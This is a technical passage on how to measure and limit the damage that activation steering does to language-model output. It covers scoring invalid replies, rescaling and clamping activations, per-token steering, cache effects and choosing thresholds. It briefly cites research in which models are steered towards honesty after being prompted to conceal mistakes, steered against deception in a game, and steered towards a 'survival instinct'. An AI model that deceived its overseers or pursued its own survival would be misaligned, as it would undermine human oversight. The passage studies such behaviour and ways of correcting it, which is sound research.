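Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. Without steering, it gives 100 valid answers, of which 70 are right. With steering, it gives 48 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 40 replies that the parser can't read. The steered accuracy depends on how the researcher scores those 40 replies.

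| Treatment of the 40 invalid replies | Steered accuracy | Change from unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 48 / 100 = 48% | −22 points |
| Drop them | 48 / 60 = 80% | +10 points |
| Guess at random | (48 + 10) / 100 = 58% | −12 points |

Counting invalid outputs as wrong measures how often a user would get a correct, readable answer. Dropping them measures accuracy when the model does answer, but the remaining questions may be the easier ones, so the rise to 80 per cent may not be an improvement. Replacing them with random guesses estimates the score of a user who guesses when no answer appears, but it hides collapse, because a model that answered nothing would still score about 25 per cent. Reporting all three counts (48 right, 12 wrong and 40 invalid) lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

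Without those counts, even a large drop in accuracy can be ambiguous. Sprejer and colleagues counted missing answer tags as wrong, and found accuracy close to random guessing when they steered the smaller Llama model towards "educational". The model may have lost its ability to answer the questions, or it may only have stopped using the answer format. Accuracy would fall to the same level if 61 per cent of replies lacked a tag and the rest were as accurate as before.

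When steering is meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour, counting invalid replies as negatives can make incoherent output look like success. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 60 replies out of 100. After it is steered against sycophancy, it agrees in 20, disagrees in 20 and writes nonsense in 60. The rate of agreement has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent of all replies, but it is still 50 per cent of valid ones.

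The same question arises for some tests of free behaviour. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering raised the honesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies when told to, from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. In Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to identify a deceptive player, steering raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent. The post also reports that its methods largely avoided damaging the model's capabilities. This matters for the win rate because crewmates would probably also beat a deceptive player that could no longer write coherent sentences.

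In Morise's question-writing experiment, described earlier, a judge had to assign each output to the most suitable of seven question types, so even a garbled output would count as one of them. Morise therefore compared methods only at settings where the average score for fluency and format was at least 4.5 out of 5 on Llama, or 4.9 on Gemma. Some outputs could still fail at these averages. Over 200 outputs, an average of 4.5 would allow 20 zeros if all the others scored 5, and 4.9 would allow 4.

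### Why multiple-choice results don't establish good free text

A forced choice usually tests one token, while steering can damage any of the hundreds of tokens in a written reply. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of an odd word at each token spoiled most 200-token replies, but answer mass might fall only from 1.00 to 0.99. The prompt of a multiple-choice test also supplies the options and the format, whereas in free text the model has to maintain these by itself.

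Low answer mass also doesn't reliably mean that a reply is poor. The model may tend to explain before answering, and its full reply may be excellent. Steering can also change the tone or content of an explanation without changing the final choice.

Clark publishes a few written replies with their log-odds. One prompt asks OLMo-3-7B-Think whether to tell the boss a white lie after arriving late because of a party. The model answered "Yes" at all three steering strengths.

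| Steering | Log-odds of "Yes" (nats) | Part of the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Towards honesty | 1.125 | Warns that the boss might discover the truth |
| None | 0.625 | Says a lie avoids an explanation that might bring further scrutiny |
| Towards dishonesty | 1.000 | Suggests a plausible excuse may preserve a good relationship |

Clark describes these as "smooth, monotonic score changes", but the log-odds rise in both steering directions. Steering towards honesty made the model more likely to recommend the lie, even though its reasoning sounded more cautious. The replies are fluent, which is some evidence that this adapter leaves short text readable. But they are a single example that Clark selected as a clean demonstration, so they don't show how often the written reasoning and the choice disagree.

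Sprejer and colleagues provide broader evidence, because they scored both the written reasoning and the final answer of each steered reply. About a third of the least coherent replies still ended with the correct letter. Each question had four options, so random guessing would produce many of these correct answers, but each one counts as much toward accuracy as a correct answer with readable reasoning.

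## Limiting the change made to the activations

Perplexity filters and answer checks find damage only after the model has written the reply. Researchers can act earlier by limiting how far steering moves the activations. The usual argument is that a model's later layers work properly only on activations like those in training, so text breaks down when steering produces activations outside that range. Researchers can limit the size of the change, its strength on each input, which tokens receive it, or what the model stores in memory from those tokens.

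### Activations outside the usual range

Training adjusts each layer to give useful results on the activations that real text produces, but it does little to control what the layer does with other activations. Similarly, a curve fitted to measurements taken between 0 and 30 degrees still gives a number at 200 degrees, but no data has tested that number. If steering pushes an activation far outside the usual range, each later block adds its own untested result to the residual stream.

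*A Coin Flip Per Token*, which steers with sparse-autoencoder features, offers some evidence that unusual activations damage the text. As steering strength and the share of tokens steered increased, so did perplexity, repetition, and the distance between the steered and unsteered residual stream. But stronger steering also increases the intended effect, which can ruin text even if the activations stay in their usual range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model has no later layers that could receive an unfamiliar input, yet strong steering still gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. A better test would vary the distance from the usual range while holding the intended effect constant.

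### Rescaling and clamping

The same study uses two guards on the activation itself. The first is norm preservation, which restores the activation's original length after the addition:

h′ ← h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

The second is clamping. It takes the projection of the activation on v, which is how far the activation extends along the steering direction, and moves it back into a permitted range if it lies outside. With v scaled to length 1 and s = h′·v, the rule is

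h′ ← h′ + (clamp(s) − s) v

In the experiments, the activation's component along v had to stay between 0 and 40, so steering away from a behaviour could remove that component but couldn't make it negative.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the guards. The first coordinate is the activation's projection on v, and the second represents everything else the activation encodes. Suppose α is 4 and the upper limit on the projection is 2.

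| Step | Activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Add 4v | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Rescale to the original length | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 |
| Clamp the projection | (2, 1.8) | 2.69 |

Rescaling cuts the second coordinate from 3 to 1.8, although the steering vector did not change it. Clamping then changes the length that rescaling had restored. Together, the two guards halve the push along v from 4 to 2.

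The paper's main test of the guards was on Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxicity. With the guards on, perplexity fell from roughly 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third of its unguarded level. The paper attributes the gains to keeping activations natural, not to weaker steering, because α was the same in both conditions. But the same α produces a smaller shift once the model rescales or clamps the result. The comparison also covers only perplexity and repetition, so it doesn't show whether toxicity fell as far with the guards on. The guarded condition included a repetition penalty of 1.1, which would reduce repetition even if the other two guards did nothing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen strengths were only 2 to 2.5, so an upper limit of 40 may rarely have applied.

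### Is the original length the right one?

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested norm preservation more directly. It describes each activation by its length and its concept score, the cosine of its angle to v. In the example above, (4, 3) and (2.4, 1.8) both have a concept score of 0.8, because rescaling changes an activation's length but not its direction.

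Researchers first checked whether an activation's direction or its length encodes a concept. They trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 92.5 per cent of the time with the full activation, 92.4 per cent with only its direction, and 53.4 per cent with only its length. The other models and datasets gave similar results. Length therefore carries almost no information about these concepts, which seems to be a good reason to leave it unchanged.

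The next step was to compare six ways of steering along the same difference-of-means vector.

| Method | Keeps the original length | Gives every token the same concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition (CAA) | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | Yes | No |
| Addition with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a set concept score | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a set angle | Yes | No |
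| Rotation to a set score, then multiplying the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

To reach a concept score γ from a starting score c and length r, the third method uses

α = r [γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c]

For the activation (0, 3) and a target of 0.8, this gives α = 4 and the result (4, 3). Rotation to the same score gives (2.4, 1.8). The two results point in the same direction, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from their lengths.

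Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage as the steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages divided by the unsteered model's perplexity on the same passages. Because people wrote the passages, repetitive output can't lower the ratio the way it can when a filter scores the model's own replies. But the ratio counts the intended shift as damage and doesn't show how the steered model's replies would read.

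Keeping activations at their original length did not reliably keep the output coherent. Addition gave nearly the same perplexity with or without rescaling to that length. Rotation by a set angle also preserves length, but at high strengths it gave much higher perplexity than rescaled addition. When the researchers matched the concept score at every token, addition gave much lower perplexity than rotation at high scores, and better accuracy on MMLU.

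The last method holds the concept score fixed and changes only β to isolate length. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task gain is in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
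| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

In the last row, which the paper emphasises, making the activation 20 per cent longer cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity is still 83.5 times its normal value and the model is useless. At a concept score of 0.3, steering achieves most of the task gain, and the activation's length makes almost no difference. For anyone choosing a setting from this table, rotating the activation less would work better than lengthening it.

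Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. This seems inconsistent with how most transformers work, because each block normalises its input. Multiplying (2.4, 1.8) by 1.2 gives (2.88, 2.16), which has the same proportions, so the next block uses the same vector after normalisation. The extra length does make the residual stream larger relative to what later blocks add to it. If an unusual direction makes those blocks produce worse outputs, the extra length would reduce the harm from their additions, which could explain the result equally well.

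The result is compatible with the idea that activations have a usual range of lengths. In the six instruction-tuned models, the standard deviation of activation length across generated tokens was between 11 and 21 per cent of the mean. An increase of 20 per cent is therefore one or two standard deviations, which leaves most activations at an ordinary length. The study does count against the stricter rule that each token's activation must keep exactly its original length.

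### A separate strength for each input

A fixed steering strength α can be too weak for one activation and too strong for another. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets α separately at each token and layer to the largest value that keeps the activation within the range of examples that already show the target behaviour.

They collect activations at the last token of prompts where the model naturally shows the behaviour and of prompts where it doesn't. They then reduce the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and keep enough of these to cover 40 per cent of the variance. In the reduced space, they measure distance from the positive examples with

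d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the examples' mean and Σ their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations between directions. The limit is the distance that 95 per cent of the positive examples fall within.

Suppose the positive examples have a mean of (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 0.5 along v and 1 in the other direction. If they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with no correlation, the 95 per cent limit is a distance of 2.45. An activation at (0, 3) gets α = 4.2, while one at (2.5, 3), which is already close to the mean, gets α = 1.7. No α brings (0, 6) within the limit, so the method uses α = 3, which brings it as close as possible.

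The method always uses the largest permitted α, so it moves activations to the edge of the range when it can, further out than about 95 per cent of the natural examples. The distance also leaves out 60 per cent of the variance, and it is based on activations at the ends of prompts, although the method applies it throughout the reply. Vogels and colleagues found that steering performance in Gemma 2 2B was best and most stable when they kept 30 to 42 per cent of the variance, so keeping more isn't an easy fix. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating distances in many dimensions.

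The method steers a layer only if v separates the positive and negative examples well there, with an F1 score above 0.7.

The baselines were CAA with fixed factors of 1 and 1.5, and MERA, which steers only when the activation's projection on v is below a threshold and then moves the activation until its projection reaches the threshold. Success is the share of replies lacking the target behaviour that steering corrected. If steering made matters worse, success is instead the negative of the share of good replies that it spoiled. The success scores are averages over six models for two open-ended tasks, which test hallucination and myopia, the preference for a small immediate reward.

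| Method | Hallucination: success | Hallucination: perplexity | Myopia: success | Myopia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 3.7 |
| CAA, factor 1.5 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| CAA, factor 1 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 3.6 |

On these tasks, In-Distribution Steering and MERA are about equal. The paper reports a clear advantage over MERA because its averages include a third task, on refusals, where MERA's text collapsed. The resulting average perplexity is 4.7 for In-Distribution Steering and 7.7 for MERA. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA's threshold on a dataset of spam text messages, so the text may have collapsed because the threshold didn't transfer to a very different task.

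CAA's lower success and lower perplexity could both result from much less steering overall. On Gemma 2 2B, CAA with a factor of 1 had an average factor of only 0.08 across layers and tokens, which implies that it steered about one layer in twelve. In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.21 on hallucination and 0.33 on myopia.

The results on these two tasks don't support the paper's link between large average factors and collapse. On myopia, In-Distribution Steering used a larger average factor than MERA (0.33 against 0.28), but Gemma's perplexity was almost the same (3.98 and 3.92). On hallucination, MERA used the larger average factor, and perplexity was again almost equal. The results table gives no unsteered perplexity, so it doesn't show how much damage any of the methods did.

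### Using a classifier to choose the tokens

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that prompting changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, in patterns that a small network can predict from the activations. Adding the same vector at every token also changes the activations at many tokens that a prompt would barely affect.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a classifier to choose the tokens. The study trains a logistic regression on activations from aligned and misaligned replies, averaging the activations over each reply. The classifier supplies both a steering direction and a boundary m, the projection at which it considers the two classes equally likely. The study then compares three rules for a token with projection ρ:

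- fixed addition adds the same vector to every token;
- target projection leaves a token alone if ρ is at least m, and otherwise moves its projection to a set value above the aligned examples' mean;
- mirror projection also leaves a token alone if ρ is at least m, and otherwise adds 2α(m − ρ), which at α = 1 reflects it across the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 2, fixed addition adds 2, and the target is 4. Three tokens would change as follows.

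| Projection before | Fixed addition | Target projection | Mirror, α = 1 | Mirror, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Target projection treats two nearly identical tokens very differently if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Mirror projection barely moves a token just below the boundary, but a large α moves the most misaligned tokens furthest past it.

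In the main tests, Llama 3.3 70B received a system prompt telling it to conceal its mistakes or to dismiss people's feelings, and was then steered back towards honesty or compassion. A separate language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The coherence score covered fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
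|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Choosing the tokens did not improve coherence for honesty. For compassion, coherence did improve, but the methods with higher coherence also produced less compassion, so weaker steering may account for some of the difference. The table also can't show whether a method can badly damage text, because the researchers chose only layers and strengths that kept each method's coherence within 90 per cent of the aligned baseline.

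The advantage of choosing tokens is clearer in the other tests. With fixed addition, quality dropped sharply after small changes in layer or strength, and general capability fell on all three benchmarks even at the chosen settings. In ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, coherence declined under fixed addition but held up under the other two methods. Fixed addition also caused the most repetition between turns, and mirror projection the least.

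Target projection reduced capability when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty. Tokens from ordinary benchmark questions had projections below or near the honesty boundary, so the method moved many of them all the way to the target even though they involved no dishonesty. Mirror projection preserved capability better, probably because it makes only small changes near the boundary.

The chosen settings are hard to explain if coherence depends simply on keeping activations within their usual range. The honesty target was 36 standard deviations above the mean of the aligned examples, yet coherence was 87. The compassion target was 24 above the mean, with coherence of 91. This is partly because the standard deviations were calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary much less than single tokens do. The same targets may be only a few standard deviations from the mean for single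 tokens, so anyone setting a limit in standard deviations has to specify what they measure.

### Steering only the early tokens

A simpler way to choose which tokens to steer is by position. The ICML study of generation collapse cited earlier reported that steering only the early tokens reduces collapse. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that, across four models and five tasks, steering a short prefix, sometimes a single token, often preserved more general capability than steering every token, with a comparable effect on behaviour.

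One steered token can affect a whole reply because it influences later tokens through attention, which computes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions. Suppose four earlier positions each have a weight of 0.05. Shifting all four contributions by d changes the sum by 0.2d, and so does shifting one of them by 4d. A strong push at one position can therefore have the same effect as weak pushes at several. It also moves that one activation four times as far, so if this arrangement preserves capability, the number of tokens affected must matter as well as the distance from the usual range.

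The results in *A Coin Flip Per Token* for Gemma 2 2B suggest that early steering is enough for some behaviours but not others. The study steers either a random selection of tokens or only the first 32 or 64. In the second case, it randomly chooses once per reply whether to steer, so at a probability of 0.9 about one reply in ten gets no steering.

| Tokens steered | Share of all tokens | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
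|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 | 0.27 | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 | 0.53 | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random | 0.87 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering the first 32 tokens achieves most of the effect on toxicity, and steering the next 32 adds almost nothing, probably because a reply that begins politely tends to stay polite. For fear, steering twice as many tokens nearly doubles the gain, and steering most of the reply works much better than that. When roughly the same share of tokens is steered, choosing early tokens has no consistent advantage over choosing random ones, since most of the differences are within the reported variation.

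In the same model, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, which supports steering fewer of them. But the best steering strength tended to rise as the share fell, so a researcher who steers half as many tokens may have to steer each one more strongly, which reduces the benefit somewhat.

### What steered tokens leave in memory

Steering can affect a reply even after the researcher switches it off. At every layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. Because keys and values don't change once computed, the model caches them and reuses them for every later token, including those generated after steering stops.

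If a researcher steers a token at layer 13, every later layer computes and stores that token's key and value from the altered stream. Later tokens attend to these stored entries whether or not they are steered themselves. Steering only the first tokens relies on these entries to carry the intended effect forward, but they can also carry damage.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* provides a measure of how much influence the stored entries have. With fixed addition at the same layer and strength, steering only the reply raised honesty from 24 to 38, while steering the prompt as well raised it to 75. The model doesn't write the prompt, so steering the prompt can affect the reply only through the choice of its first token and through the reply tokens' attention to the prompt's altered entries. Coherence was 91 when only the reply was steered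 and 89 when both were. For compassion, steering only the reply gave a score of 62 and steering both gave 78, while coherence fell from 93 to 87.

Altered keys and queries can also draw attention to the wrong tokens. Suppose a relevant token has a score of 2 and an irrelevant one has a score of 0, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If steering raises the irrelevant token's score to 3, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the model takes most of its information from the irrelevant token. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged. Methods that steer only some tokens change only some of the keys, so they may disturb the weights more than the small number of changes suggests.

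Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus*, argue that this rerouting of attention is a primary reason steering harms reasoning and the retrieval of information from the context. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, preserves the attention patterns on a small set of tokens that the model relies on for reasoning. If the change to a query is orthogonal to a token's key, the dot product of the query and key stays the same, and so does the token's attention score.

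Another remedy is to discard the cache after a steered turn in a conversation and run the finished text through the unsteered model, which replaces the altered keys and values with normal ones. This takes an extra pass over the text, and the steered words remain in the context. It would also remove any of the intended effect stored in the cache, so the next turn may need steering again. Continuing the same text with the altered cache and with the rebuilt one would show how much of a decline over several turns comes from the altered cache and how much from the words.

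### Ordinary activations in the wrong context

An activation can look typical on every test and still be wrong for its context. Suppose a model is about to complete "The capital of Japan is", and someone replaces its activation with the one from "The capital of France is". The new activation comes from real text, so its length, its projection on v and its Mahalanobis distance can all be ordinary, yet the model may well answer "Paris". Steering could cause a smaller version of the same mistake by moving an activation to a place that is common in other contexts but doesn't fit this one, and the resulting text might still be fluent.

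Aparin and Gaintseva rotated an activation to a set concept score, then turned its remaining component by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The activation's length and concept score stayed the same, so neither a norm check nor a clamp on the projection would have detected the change. But perplexity rose by 22 or 23 per cent, depending on the direction of the turn.

The harm also depended on the direction in which the component turned. Perplexity rose by 15 and 21 per cent when it turned towards random directions, and by 43 and 32 per cent when it turned towards the directions in which activations normally vary most. Mahalanobis distance counts a given change as smaller in a direction of high variation, so it would rate the more harmful changes as smaller. Each of these figures is an average over only two cases, but the pattern makes sense, because the directions in which activations vary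 most are likely to be the ones that distinguish one context from another.

In-Distribution Steering can have the same problem, because its permitted range comes from many different prompts pooled together. A limit could account for context by comparing each steered activation with the unsteered activation for the same text. But the intended change also moves the activation away from its unsteered value, so a strict limit would suppress the intended behaviour along with the damage, as a strict limit on next-token divergence does.

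## Combining the checks to choose a steering setting

No single check catches every kind of damage from steering, and every check can reject good text. The table shows how the checks from the earlier sections handle the main failures and three kinds of good output. Its entries apply when divergence is averaged over the tokens of the steered reply, perplexity has only an upper limit, and the judge is given the prompt but no source text or answer key.

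| Output | Divergence | Perplexity | Repetition | Answer validity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled words | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses if the answer line survives | Catches |
| Loop | Often misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if no answer appears | Catches |
| Early stop | Sometimes catches | Misses | Misses | Catches | Often misses |
| Fluent reply to a different question | Sometimes catches | Misses | Misses | Misses if the format is right | Sometimes catches |
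| Invented fact or wrong answer | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Good text in a very different style | Wrongly rejects | Sometimes wrongly rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Good code or song lyrics | Accepts | Accepts | Wrongly rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Right answer in an unexpected form | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Wrongly rejects | Accepts |

The judge often misses replies that stop too early because of its instructions. The AxBench prompts, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reproduces, instruct the judge to ignore completeness when it scores fluency and to consider only the topic when it scores instruction relevance. A reply that stops after one relevant sentence can therefore get full marks. None of the checks in the table detects invented facts, so a task that requires factual accuracy also needs a comparison with the source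 or the correct answers.

### A procedure

No established standard exists for combining these checks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the current practice for setting steering strength as ad hoc tuning. The procedure below combines steps from separate studies.

1. Generate a few hundred unsteered replies at the length and decoding settings of real use, and fix every threshold on them.
2. Generate steered replies to the same prompts over a range of layers and strengths.
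3. Run the checks that need little compute: whether the reply ended properly, whether it contains a valid answer, repetition, perplexity and divergence.
4. Have a judge score only the replies that pass.
5. Choose the setting at which the largest share of all replies, including the rejected ones, pass every check and show the target behaviour.
6. Test that setting on new prompts, using at least one measure that played no part in the choice.

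The length in step 1 can greatly change the result. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tuned several methods on the first reply of a conversation and then let Qwen3-8B continue for 20 turns. With CAA, the share of replies that the judge found at least somewhat fluent fell from 65 to 13 per cent because the model got stuck in loops. The share expressing the concept stayed at about half, so checking only the first reply or the concept score would have missed the drop in fluency.

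### Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a researcher sets four checks so that each rejects 5 per cent of good replies. If their errors are independent, the checks together reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent, of good replies. If they all reject the same good replies, the total is 5 per cent, and if no two reject the same good reply, it is 20 per cent.

The easiest way to find the real combined failure rate is to run all the checks on the unsteered replies and count how many fail at least one. If 18 per cent fail without steering, a steered pass rate of 80 per cent is close to the unsteered rate of 82 per cent. To keep the combined failure rate at 5 per cent, four independent checks could each reject only about 1.3 per cent of unsteered replies. That is roughly four replies in 300, so a few dozen unsteered replies are too few to set the limits.

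A check will probably reject good steered replies more often than good unsteered ones, because steering deliberately makes replies unusual. Reading a sample of the rejected replies would show whether the check is mostly removing nonsense or the intended behaviour.

A threshold can apply to single replies or to a setting's average score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses averages. For personality traits and emotions, it accepts a steering strength if fluency and prompt adherence both exceed 85 out of 100, then picks the accepted strength with the largest effect. If one reply in ten scores 0 and the others score 95, the average is still above 85.

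Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, count replies instead. They steered three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and accepted a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies scored at least 1 out of 2 for fluency. They added this rule because a judge can mistake nonsense for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination. (Their limitations section words the rule slightly differently, so that exactly 28 would also pass.)

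With only 32 replies, whether a setting passes depends heavily on chance. If a tenth of a setting's replies aren't fluent, it would pass about 60 per cent of the time, and if a fifth aren't, about 9 per cent. Hundia and colleagues report that most settings produced either very few bad replies or a large majority of bad ones, in which case the exact cut-off matters little, but they didn't test other cut-offs.

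### Searching fewer settings

Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 settings for each behaviour and model. A full sweep with 32 replies per setting and two judge scores per reply requires 7,040 scores. They tried to find the best layers in advance by measuring how well the vector separates the examples used to build it.

They project each example's activation onto the steering direction and scale the result so that the positive examples average +1 and the negative ones −1. The discriminability index is then

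d′ = |mean(positive) − mean(negative)| / √[½ (var(positive) + var(negative))]

If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 2/0.5 = 4. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. The calculation uses activations the researcher already has, so it needs no extra model runs.

Steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ cuts the sweep to 15 settings and 960 judge scores. For open-ended replies, with vectors averaged over all the tokens of the example replies, the best of those three layers achieved a median of 100 per cent of the improvement found by the full sweep, and the single layer with the highest d′ achieved 89 per cent. With vectors taken only from the last token of each example, the three layers achieved 90 per cent and the single layer 33 per cent. Choosing layers by d′ sometimes missed much better ones. When steering Llama 3.1 8B towards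 a survival instinct, the three chosen layers reached a score of 0.50, while the best layer reached 0.76. A high d′ also doesn't show that the text will be coherent, so the fluency rule still has to be applied at each chosen layer.

The strengths need a finer search than the layers because quality can drop abruptly from one strength to the next. In the Gemma 2 2B sweep from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, the intended effect levelled off as strength grew, but the text kept getting worse. The strengths just below the plateau are therefore worth testing more closely.

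Measuring divergence can narrow the range of steering strengths before anyone generates full replies. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to move a model from one answer to another, such as from Hawaii to Oklahoma, and treats KL(unsteered‖steered) of 12 or more at the first position as a sign that the intervention can't succeed. If a trial exceeds 12, the procedure fits a straight line to KL against the steering multiplier, finds where the line reaches 12, and tries again at 80 per cent of that multiplier, rounded down. For example, if the line were 4 + 0.5M, it would reach a KL of 12 at M = 16, and the next trial would use M = 12. Because a KL of 12 is a very large change and the measurement covers only one position, this check rules out only extreme strengths and can't establish that the remaining ones are safe.

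*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives some support for screening whole replies by cross-entropy, a related measure. In its test on Qwen3.6-27B, adding the same vector at every token raised cross-entropy at higher strengths, and the judge reported a parallel loss of coherence.

### Counting only the replies that pass

Suppose a researcher generates 100 replies at each of two strengths and runs the checks.

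| | Strength 4 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass the checks | 90 | 40 |
| Replies that pass and show the target behaviour | 54 | 30 |
| Success among replies that pass | 60% | 75% |
| Success among all replies | 54% | 30% |
| Average tries to get a reply that passes | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Average tries to get one that passes and succeeds | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Strength 6 scores higher if the researcher counts only the surviving replies, but strength 4 scores higher if every reply counts. The surviving replies at strength 6 may also come from easier prompts. Strength 4 might have succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time on those 40 prompts, so a fair comparison needs the same prompts for both strengths. Klerings and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by all outputs, and Michaelov and colleagues avoid it by combining their three conditions into one pass or fail for each story ending.

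Strength 6 may still be a reasonable choice if the system can regenerate a reply until one passes. Users then see only replies that pass, and 75 per cent of those show the behaviour, though each reply takes 2.5 tries on average. If the system can also detect the behaviour automatically, it can keep trying until a reply both passes and shows the behaviour. In that case, strength 4 gives the same result with fewer tries.

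The average of 2.5 tries holds only if every prompt has the same 40 per cent chance of passing. If half the prompts pass 70 per cent of the time and half pass 10 per cent of the time, the overall rate is still 40 per cent, but the average number of tries is 5.7. A limit of five tries would leave 59 per cent of the difficult prompts without an acceptable reply.

Resampling also magnifies the effect of the checks' mistakes. Suppose the checks accept every good reply but let one bad reply in ten through. If 40 of every 100 replies pass at strength 6, about 33 of those 40 are good and 7 are bad, so about a sixth of the replies users see are bad. At strength 4, about 1 in 80 of the replies they see is bad.

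### Survivor bias in published comparisons

The same effect can occur when whole targets drop out of an average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces CCS, which takes the difference between the target concept's mean and the mean over all the concepts, then removes directions along which the other concepts vary. The paper chooses settings separately at several quality thresholds. These are the average improvements over unsteered text for five personality traits.

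| Method | Threshold 50 | Threshold 85 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +37% | +29% | +17% |
| Linear-AcT | +26% | +24% | +25% |
| RepE | +14% | +11% | +14% |

A stricter threshold leaves fewer strengths to choose from, so it shouldn't make steering more effective. RepE's average rises between 85 and 90 because the paper dropped a trait that RepE handled badly once it had no acceptable strength left. Linear-AcT's lead at 90 has a similar problem, since on Gemma its average covers four traits and the CCS average covers all five. Scoring a trait with no acceptable strength as zero improvement would keep every trait in the average.

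The paper states that its sweep of strengths began at zero. If that holds for Linear-AcT, unsteered Gemma must have missed the threshold of 90 on the lost trait. Setting the threshold based on unsteered output would have avoided this.

For AxBench, the paper handles lost concepts differently, keeping only those for which every method still has an acceptable setting. This makes the methods comparable at any one threshold, but the set of concepts changes between thresholds. All 50 concepts remain at a quality threshold of 1.2 out of 2, 32 at 1.5, 11 at 1.6 and none at 1.7. CCS's lead over the next-best method shrinks from 186 percentage points of improvement at a threshold of 1.0 to 46 at 1.5 and 4 at 1.6. Much of its advantage therefore comes from settings that a strict quality limit would exclude, although 11 concepts are too few to establish how the methods compare at strict thresholds.

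### Selecting, training and rejecting with the same check

A researcher can use a check to choose a steering setting, to train a steering vector, or to reject replies once the model is in use. Each of these weakens the check as evidence, some more than others.

Selecting among a few settings does the least harm, but it still favours lucky results. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 54 per cent. If a researcher tests each on 32 separate prompts, the best will appear to succeed about 67 per cent of the time on average. With 400 prompts each, the figure falls to about 58 per cent. Hundia and colleagues avoid reporting an inflated figure by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring its success on another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cross-validates two settings of its own method but afterwards picks the strength with the highest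 score, so its absolute scores are probably somewhat too high for every method.

Training applies much more optimisation pressure. If the training objective penalises divergence, low divergence afterwards mainly shows that the optimiser reduced the penalty, and it may have done so while damaging the output in ways that add little divergence.

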